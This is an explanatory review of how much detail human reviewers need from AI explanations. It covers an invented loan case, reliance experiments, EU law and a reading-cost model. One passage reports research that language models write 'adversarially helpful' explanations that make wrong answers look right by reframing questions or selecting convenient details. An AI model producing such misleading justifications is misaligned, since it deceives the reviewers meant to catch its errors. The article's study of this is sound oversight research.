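# How much detail human reviewers need from explanations of AI decisions

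## What does a reviewer need an explanation for?

An explanation of an AI decision is information that helps a person understand how the system reached it. The field that produces such explanations, explainable AI (XAI), exists largely because many AI models are opaque. For example, a neural network that rates borrowers works through a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of studies with human participants, defines explanations broadly, including the reasons for a single prediction, the model's overall accuracy, and facts about its training data.

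A reviewer is someone who must accept, change or reject what an AI system has decided or recommended before it takes effect. Examples are a radiologist who rechecks a scan that a system has flagged and a loan officer who signs off a credit decision. Review only makes sense if the AI is sometimes wrong, so an explanation is useful to a reviewer mainly when it helps to find the errors. How much detail that takes is less obvious. An error may not show in a one-line explanation, but it can be hard to find in twenty pages, which also take time to read when the AI was right.

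### One refused loan, explained four ways

In an invented example, an applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system scores applicants from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 50. It gives this applicant 41 and labels them "not creditworthy". A loan officer must confirm or overturn the result.

The system counted debts of €13,000, which wrongly includes a €9,000 car loan that the applicant paid off in March. The system took its figure from a credit register extract dated January. A bank statement in the applicant's file shows the final payment.

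One way to explain the decision is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the decision one way or the other. Suppose the average applicant scores 58, and the system takes off two points for every €1,000 of debt above an average of €3,500. Debts of €13,000 then cost 19 points. A short time in the current job costs another 6, and a good income adds 8:

58 − 19 − 6 + 8 = 41

The officer can see that debt decided the case, but not that the debt figure is out of date. With the true figure of €4,000, the score would be 59, a comfortable pass. This model is a simple sum, so the contributions come straight from it. For an opaque model, a separate procedure has to estimate them from outside. Ma names LIME and SHAP as two widely used examples.

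A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Here, the explanation is that the system would have approved the loan if the debts had been €8,500 or less. This is shorter than the attribution, and it gives the officer something definite to check, namely whether the debts really are above €8,500.

A written rationale gives the reasons in prose, and a language model can now write one for any decision: "The applicant's existing debts are high relative to income, and time in the current job is short." Both claims follow from the data the system had. A careful colleague might have written the same thing, which is probably a reason to worry, because a reviewer would see nothing in it that needs checking.

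Finally, the bank could provide a full report that lists each input with its source and date, along with the contributions, the counterfactual, similar past applicants, the system's confidence and its accuracy on earlier loans. This report includes the clue, the January date for the car loan, but on only one of perhaps sixty lines. If it shows every officer the same sixty lines at once, it is a static report. A designer could instead show the rationale and let the officer open the rest on demand.

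The proof that the AI was wrong is in the bank statement, not in any of the four versions of the explanation. An explanation can give the officer a reason to check the statement, and the four versions differ a good deal in how likely they are to do that.

### The developer and the applicant want something else

A developer who maintains the scoring model wants to know whether it makes systematic errors, for example on everyone who has recently repaid a debt, so finding one stale car loan is of little use. The developer needs what Ma calls a global explanation, which covers the model's overall logic, rather than a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. Sixty lines per case, over a thousand cases, might suit a developer with software to sort them, but an officer with a queue of applicants could not use that much detail.

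The applicant wants to contest the refusal or get a different answer next time. Ma illustrates counterfactuals with nearly the same case, in which a rejected borrower wants to know how to get approved. This applicant also remembers paying off the car, so they would see the error as soon as they read that debts above €8,500 led to the refusal. The officer doesn't know the car is paid off and would find the same sentence plausible.

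The officer may also be better placed than the applicant to spot a mistake. Suppose the debt figure had been correct, but the system had penalised a nurse for changing hospitals, as though that were unstable employment. An experienced officer might find the 6-point deduction for time in the job suspicious, while the applicant would have no idea whether such a deduction is normal. So whether an explanation works depends partly on what its reader already knows and can check, and technical completeness can't make up for a lack of that knowledge or ability. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a review article for general readers, argues that details such as which parameters the AI weighed most heavily are often unhelpful to the person using it, and sometimes confusing.

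### Counting the errors that get through

Two things can go wrong when a person reviews AI output. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the loan officer reviews ten decisions, of which the AI got seven right:

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
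|---|---|---|
| AI right (7 cases) | 6 (appropriate reliance) | 1 (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (3 cases) | 2 (over-reliance) | 1 (appropriate reliance) |

The officer ends up with seven correct decisions out of ten, the same as an officer who accepted everything without reading it. Their overall accuracy is identical, although the first officer caught one error and spoiled one good decision. The difference shows when over-reliance and under-reliance are measured separately. The first officer over-relied in two cases of three and under-relied in one of seven, while the second over-relied in all three and never under-relied. Accuracy nevertheless remains the most common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen over-reliance and only eight under-reliance.

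Under-reliance deserves more attention. The In-Mind article collects cases in which people working with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, because they overrule it when it is right. In one study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans, experienced radiologists were accurate about 60% of the time and the AI 80%. An explanation that made officers suspicious of every decision would be useless, even though it would let no error through.

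When an officer accepts an AI's wrong refusal, the AI may have misled them, or they might have refused without it. To tell which, many experimenters have participants decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter: a person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can keep their answer or switch to the AI's right one. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind.

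It isolates the AI's influence well, but it fits the loan case badly because the officer gets the verdict along with the file and so makes no first decision to compare. More importantly, the four outcomes leave out every case in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, and an officer who worked from the January extract would have made the same mistake as the system. The plain count in the table seems a better measure of whether errors get through.

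Other measures record how far people change their answers to match the AI's, whether or not its advice is good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people drop their own answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

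Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than measuring whether they caught more errors, but the two can give different results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates answers by DeepSeek R1, a language model, to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew some science but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation or none.

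The group that read an argument for the AI's answer rated its explanation helpful most often, saying in 83% of responses that it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They also accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% in the group with no explanation. Another group, which read arguments both for and against the answer, rated the explanation helpful in 72.4% of responses and accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers.

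These gaps rest on roughly a hundred judgments of wrong answers per group, so they could be due to chance. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, so the share of wrong answers among those participants accepted fell from 47.3% to 43.9%. But a reviewer's task is to stop wrong decisions, and there is no sign that the most popular explanation helped with that.

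A comparison within one group supports the same conclusion. Participants who read the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, judged the answer correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they did not. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. The difference doesn't show that liking an explanation makes people worse at the task, because the unconvincing traces mostly came with wrong answers.

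Trust has a similar problem, since a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis point out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measures trust in several ways and includes a task in which participants flag errors in the AI's reasoning, because what people report feeling does not reliably predict what they do. Felt understanding is no better as a substitute measure. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which develops a questionnaire on how predictable people find a system, treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related outcomes that cannot replace one another.

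An explanation may also misstate what the model did. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model answered the questions and a different model wrote the one-sided arguments. Participants still rated these arguments as a better guide to how the AI had reached its answer than the answering model's own trace. The trace may not accurately record the model's computation either.

### What the law requires

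European law treats the applicant and the reviewer separately. For the applicant, the leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what that meant. The Vienna court's expert thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the exact value the system had assigned to her on each factor.

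The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Vienna court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

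The case also shows that an explanation can contradict the decision it is meant to explain. According to the Vienna court, the information the customer had received pointed to very good credit standing, although the profiling had rated her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how the actual result came about.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's consolidated text, cover the reviewer's needs. *Article 13* requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", requirements that can conflict. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation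 bias, which is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Both articles use the word "appropriate", but neither specifies how much detail is needed or what share of errors overseers must catch.

Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, in point 5(b) of Annex III, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. The duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A private bank that puts its scoring system into service before 2 December 2027 will have to meet them only if the system's design changes significantly after that date.

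## Does more detail help reviewers catch wrong decisions?

An explanation can be made more detailed by adding lines, combining more kinds of information, giving a longer argument, or including evidence that the reader can look up. Most experimenters have varied one of the first three, or have compared AI advice with and without an explanation. Extra detail of these kinds has tended to make people slower or more confident, and has rarely made them much better at finding errors. Evidence that readers can look up has helped more, though fewer experiments have tested it.

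### What extra lines cost the reader

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much time each extra line of an explanation takes. They invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, a recommendation, and the if-then rules that had supposedly produced it. They judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules, which it did half the time. The researchers ran six experiments. In each, they recruited 100 people online and kept the 70 to 88 who did well enough on the practice questions. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had two, six or ten lines.

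Each extra line of explanation added 3.8 seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly about meals and 3.3 seconds for medicines, so ten lines took almost half a minute longer than two. Each line that defined a new concept for use elsewhere in the rules added 8.4 seconds for meals and 4.6 for medicines. Participants finished 12 to 15 seconds sooner when the definition was inside the rule that needed it, despite making the rule longer. Accuracy fell slightly as explanations got longer and otherwise changed little, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed and the practice questions had screened out the weakest participants.

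This task is narrower than a reviewer's. An error here was a mismatch between the recommendation and the rules, and the screen showed everything needed to find it. The loan officer's explanation contains no such mismatch. Its sum is correct, so an officer who checks it carefully will still confirm a wrong refusal.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared people who saw zero, one or two kinds of explanation. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four targets to attack. One group saw heat maps of which features of the game most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw bar charts that broke down the agent's predicted score for each option. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants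 predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation, if any.

At the end, the group that had seen both explanations, the maps and the bars, described the agent's strategy significantly better than the control group, which had seen neither. Yet at three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the worst at predicting the agent's choice and the control group was the best. At one of the three, a participant with no explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had learned and guessed wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Using both explanations added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added combined.

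Full detail did help some participants notice a flaw in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for damage to its own side that it was never going to cause. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bar charts. This is more like a developer finding a systematic fault than a reviewer catching one bad decision, and the participants had up to eight minutes per decision. For four of the other decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly with no explanation. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggested offering explanations on demand, so that people who need more detail can get it without burdening the others.

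### Length raises confidence

More detailed explanations take longer to read, and early evidence suggested they might also make people less discerning. Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on decision support for clinicians, in which overly detailed explanations raised trust but also created over-reliance. Short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

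*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested length directly. In its second experiment, 179 people each read answers to 40 exam or trivia questions from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Every answer opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long justification, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for answers with a long justification, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for those with a short one, and about nine for those with none.

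People were more confident in an answer with a short justification than in one with none, and more confident still when the justification was long. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, which is the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored 0.54 with long justifications and 0.57 with none, and the data favour no difference over some difference by about four to one.

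Both scores are poor, partly because the experimenters assigned the words "sure" and "not sure" without regard to the model's actual confidence. This affected explanations of every length equally, so the comparison between lengths still holds. The models are also old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the finding is about how people respond to extra text and doesn't obviously depend on a weak model.

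The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right answers from wrong ones far better than any reader did, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations. So a few words about the model's confidence seem to help people spot wrong answers more than a paragraph of reasons does. Participants still did not answer more questions correctly, probably because doubting an answer doesn't supply a better one. That matters less to a reviewer, who can send a doubtful case back or ask for more documents.

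Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar rise in confidence, but they used language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated how far off forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were, choosing between four error bands. They chose the right band 35.8% of the time when given only the forecast and its inputs, and 39.2% when also given feature attributions, figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy and a written narrative. That difference could easily be chance. Their average confidence in the judgments they got wrong rose from 3.46 to 3.90 on a five-point scale. Most of the overall rise in confidence came with the attributions and accuracy figures, before the narrative was added.

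A second test swapped in narratives written for a different week. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one, and their accuracy hardly differed. The presence of a narrative seems to have reassured them more than its content did.

The last test is the most relevant to review. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the recent consumption figures, which made the forecasts unreliable, and asked the two models acting as judges which forecasts they could rely on. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative and 15% with one. Each narrative correctly described how the forecast followed from the inputs, and so made bad inputs look sensible. The written rationale for the refused loan had the same weakness, since it accurately explained a decision based on an out-of-date debt figure. We don't know whether people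 would be reassured as easily as these two models, so the result is only a reason to run the experiment on loan officers.

### Right and wrong answers both become more convincing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave its answer alone or added a paragraph of supporting detail, three links to sources, or both. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so Theta's wrong answers were often the ones people would have guessed anyway.

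| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to a bare answer made participants agree with Theta more often in both cases. The increase was larger when Theta was right, so overall accuracy improved by about three points, but participants rejected only 17.2% of wrong answers, down from 21.8%. The one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested on exam questions had the same two effects.

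The 4.6-point rise in agreement with wrong answers is modest, but three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at around 213 million, about half of the continent's total of around 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Without any explanation, they agreed with about 73%, averaged over answers with and without links. A wrong decision is therefore harder to catch when its explanation is coherent, and language models have become much better at writing coherently since these explanations were written in 2024.

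Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. On a seven-point scale, explanations without links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so reading them apparently gave participants almost no help in judging whether to believe the answer. The explanations did satisfy participants, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, 65.3% wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave only its answer, but only 27.6% did after reading an explanation. This is a problem for anyone who plans to show reviewers a short rationale first and let them open the rest, because reviewers who find the rationale convincing may not want to read further.

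Kim and colleagues produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) had already shown that language models can write explanations that make incorrect answers look right to people and to other models, often by reframing the question or selecting details that suit the answer. Every sentence in such an explanation can be true, so a reviewer who checks it line by line may find nothing wrong.

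### An experiment with 228 evaluators

These participants were answering quiz questions for a few dollars. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to real review work. The team came from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for ventures with a social purpose. They recruited 72 experts, such as Solve staff, sponsors and reviewers, and 156 screeners from the wider community. Both groups judged which of 48 real submissions to Solve's 2024 health equity challenge should go on to the next round.

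The screening form mixed objective criteria about facts with subjective criteria that required judgment. GPT-4 assessed the submissions and recommended a pass or a fail. Evaluators then worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions, on randomly chosen submissions. The rationales were plausible arguments for the recommendations, but Lane and colleagues stress that they did not describe how GPT-4 had reached them.

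Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without AI help. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on objective grounds. When it recommended a fail on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators. The rationale may have mattered more for subjective objections because evaluators can check a factual objection against the submission but have little to check a subjective one against, so a well-written argument may carry more weight.

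Mouse-tracking data fit this reading. When the AI advised failing a submission on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on that advice overrode it more often, particularly when it came with a rationale. Clicking may not have caused the overrides, since someone who already disagrees with the advice has more reason to look into it.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a revised version of the paper, counts 3,002 decisions, about 13 per evaluator. It concludes that, under the high mental load of rapid screening, the rationales increased reliance on the AI without strengthening human judgment. Greater reliance would be welcome if the AI's advice were good, so the important comparison is between the evaluators' decisions and some standard for the right ones.

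The researchers used the verdicts of four experts as that standard. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that the recommendation alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts' verdicts, and that adding the rationale removed that improvement. With a rationale, evaluators advanced fewer submissions that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. According to iStart's trade press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers call this "asymmetric compliance", meaning that evaluators became especially likely to follow advice to reject.

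Okoone also reports that evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75% of the time whether or not its recommendation came with an explanation, against 54% when they worked alone. Evaluators made different mistakes in the two AI conditions, but an organisation that tracked only how often its reviewers agreed with the AI would have missed this.

An error here means a disagreement with the panel of four experts, who can themselves be wrong about an early-stage idea. The direction of the effect is still a concern for credit decisions, because the loan officer also faces a recommendation to refuse, and refusing feels safer to the person who signs off on the decision. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject unconventional submissions with high potential, which are presumably the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

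AI help may still be a good idea for the programme. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* puts manual screening of the more than 2,900 applications Solve received in 2025 at over 190 hours, and reports that its AI tool halved that time. It also finds that AI assistance brought reviewers, especially novices, closer to expert evaluations, but warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to reject unusual ideas. Solve is describing its own tool, but the benefit for novices is compatible with the experiment, in which the recommendation helped and the rationale did not.

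### The average effect across experiments

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, and any single one can mislead. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. All of them tested explanations on tasks in which people chose between predefined options. They covered feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by similar examples.

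People who had AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain comes from the advice itself. When Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice across 7,706 participants, the gain was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If reviewers with unexplained advice got 70 out of 100 decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, adding explanations would raise the average to 70.9.

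Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool from medical research, which checks for problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or removal of participants after the fact. In low-risk studies, the gain from explanations was 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four of the 33 studies in the 27 articles were high-risk, so there is little evidence for the last figure. Without those four, the average gain falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

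There is little sign that the small average hides large gains in some settings and large losses in others. After Haag removed five outlying results, the rest were fairly similar, with an average gain of 0.10. The type of explanation also made no significant difference, so switching from attributions to counterfactuals is unlikely to fix a design that isn't working.

A small gain in accuracy is also compatible with catching fewer errors, as the figures from Kim and colleagues show. In their experiment, an explanation without links added 11.0 points to accuracy when the AI was right and took away 4.6 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people behave the same way whatever *p* is, the change in overall accuracy is:

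11.0 × *p* − 4.6 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 0.29. An explanation that only makes reviewers defer more will therefore raise accuracy with almost any AI worth using. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by over 9 percentage points, even though reviewers let more of its mistakes through. Haag's meta-analysis measures the share of correct decisions, so it cannot distinguish this kind of gain from one that comes from reviewers catching more of the AI's mistakes. It also compares explanations with no explanation, so it provides little evidence on whether a long explanation works better than a short one.

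### Evidence that can be checked against the case

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants did best when they saw an answer with links but no explanation. Compared with an answer alone, adding three links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding only an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When participants saw both links and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, almost as high as with the answer alone. Yet they judged answers with both to be better justified than answers with only links.

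Unlike the paragraph, the links gave readers something independent of the AI's argument. The contradictions worked in a similar way. A reader who noticed that 213 million is only half of 430 million had found a fact in the explanation that counted against its conclusion. Such detail helps when the AI is wrong, whereas more reasons for the verdict mostly help when it is right.

A study of more knowledgeable people found a similar result. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with AI agents in tournaments. On the relevant questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more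 often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. One team correctly switched from an answer that one agent endorsed with 95% confidence to an alternative that the other agent gave with 80% confidence, because the explanation for the alternative cited the question's wording.

This finding was observational, and agents that cite clues well may also have been answering easier questions. Explanations also had little influence. When the researchers coded the videos, they attributed 4.4% of the revised answers to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between the agents. Gor and colleagues also found that players were drawn to explanations containing quotations, although quotations were not among the best predictors of a correct answer. Players also favoured explanations grounded in the question's clues, and those did tend to be correct. Players could therefore place the same trust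 in a quotation that only looks like evidence.

For the loan, this suggests using the available space to say where the figures came from. "Debts of €13,000, including a €9,000 car loan, from a register extract dated January" is shorter than most rationales and gives the officer a fact to check against the bank statement. The system could also warn that the extract is older than the latest statement on file. For forecasts, Lukassen and colleagues similarly recommend a separate signal that the inputs are unusual, placed before the narrative so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

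Evidence only helps people who look at it, and checking takes time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still gave the wrong answer most of the time, even though the sources were accurate. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when participants left the links closed, and part of that gap may reflect who chose to click.

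## Why does the right amount differ between reviewers and cases?

The participants who left the links closed in the experiment by Kim and colleagues may have made a reasonable choice, because checking takes effort and little depended on getting a trivia question right. A loan officer faces the same choice with every application. Whether more detail is worth reading depends on how likely the AI is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be, how good the officer is at finding mistakes, and how long the reading takes.

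### People check when checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. Someone who receives AI advice can accept it without effort, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. The paper uses a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice much easier.

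This might explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one earlier study, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation gave an estimate for each ingredient, but these were no easier to check than the total.

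Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes because they could make a maze harder, or its explanation easier, without changing anything else. Participants said which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. Others also saw its route, either as a line on the maze or as a list of moves beside it ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it far enough would find the mistake.

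In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes, presumably because people could solve those without much help. The written route contained the same moves, but it led to more over-reliance than the highlighted route in both the medium and the largest mazes. It did no better than the bare suggestion. The same facts can be easy or tedious to use, so the number of facts in an explanation is a poor measure of how demanding it is.

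In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the highlighted route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong exits. Participants also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. They were willing to give up money for easier checking. When they could choose between 100 credits for a maze with only the suggestion and a smaller reward for one with an explanation, they gave up about 19 credits (about two cents) more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

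Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because a route to an exit is a complete proof, which a reviewer can check by seeing whether it crosses a wall. The feature attribution for the refused loan offers no such test. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to attributions such as SHAP, to imperfect explanations or to decisions with serious consequences.

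The account also concerns what the reviewer personally gains and loses. Reading an explanation takes the officer's time, but the bank and the applicant bear most of the loss from a wrong decision. An officer who sensibly weighs the effort may therefore read less than the bank would like.

### What a minute of reading is worth

From the bank's point of view, the net value of reading an explanation is roughly:

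p × d × L − c × t

*p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error by reading, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, *c* is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, and *t* is the number of minutes spent reading.

In an invented example, catching a wrong decision saves the bank €2,000, and a minute of the officer's time costs €5. An officer who reads only the summary spends one minute and catches 40% of errors. An officer who reads the full report, including the summary, spends eight minutes and catches 60%. The AI is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases and 20% of doubtful ones.

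| | Summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 0.05 × 0.4 × 2,000 − 5 × 1 = €35 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000 − 5 × 8 = €20 |
| Doubtful case | 0.20 × 0.4 × 2,000 − 5 × 1 = €155 | 0.20 × 0.6 × 2,000 − 5 × 8 = €200 |

Reviewers catch more errors with the full report in both kinds of case, but the improvement is worth the cost of the extra reading only in doubtful cases. The extra seven minutes cost €35 and raise the chance of catching an error by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × €2,000 × *p*, or €400 × *p*. The full report is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 8.75%.

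Suppose 90% of cases are ordinary and 10% are doubtful. An officer who always reads only the summary produces an average of €47 a case, and one who always reads the full report produces €38. An officer who reads the summary and opens the full report only in doubtful cases produces €51.50, but has to know which cases are doubtful. If the officer instead opens the full report in a random tenth of cases, the average falls to €46.10, which is less than reading the summary alone produces.

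How good does the officer's judgment have to be? Opening the rest gains €45 in a doubtful case and loses €15 in an ordinary one. If the officer opens it in a share *h* of doubtful cases and a share *f* of ordinary ones, the average gain over the summary alone is:

0.1 × 45 × h − 0.9 × 15 × f = 4.5h − 13.5f

The gain is positive only if the officer is more than three times as likely to open the rest of the explanation in a doubtful case as in an ordinary one. An officer who chose fairly well, opening it in 60% of doubtful cases and 15% of ordinary ones, would gain about 70 cents a case.

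The formula leaves out the harm that reading can do. If the full report also led the officer to overturn an extra 1% of correct decisions, and each of those mistakes cost €2,000, the added cost would average €19 in an ordinary case, which would cancel nearly all of the report's value there. In a doubtful case it would average €16, and the full report would still be worth more than the summary.

### Recognising a doubtful case

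People adjust their reading to the case. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and then decided again. When the AI agreed with them, they spent 54% as long on the second decision as when it disagreed. Each doubling of the time they took on the first decision added 26% to the time they took on the second. Participants also took 1.9 times as long when the explanation highlighted the important features as when there was no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text description.

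Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a case needs attention, since at least one party must be wrong if there is only one right answer. This sign fails when both make the same mistake, as with the January register extract. Because they agree, the officer would probably read quickly when careful reading would have helped.

The AI's confidence is another possible sign of how much detail a reviewer needs. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications, and most of them received advice from an AI that stated its confidence. Participants followed the advice more often when the confidence was high, and found those cases easier. However, Cau and Spano had deliberately included many AI errors. In the main session, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of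 the four low-confidence ones. A reviewer who read in full only when the AI was unsure would have examined half the cases and only one of the three errors.

That pattern comes from how the researchers selected the applications, so the AI's confidence might be a better guide across a bank's whole caseload. But people respond to stated confidence whether or not it is informative, so a bank would need to check the AI's confidence against past errors before using it to decide what reviewers read.

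### How much a summary can leave out

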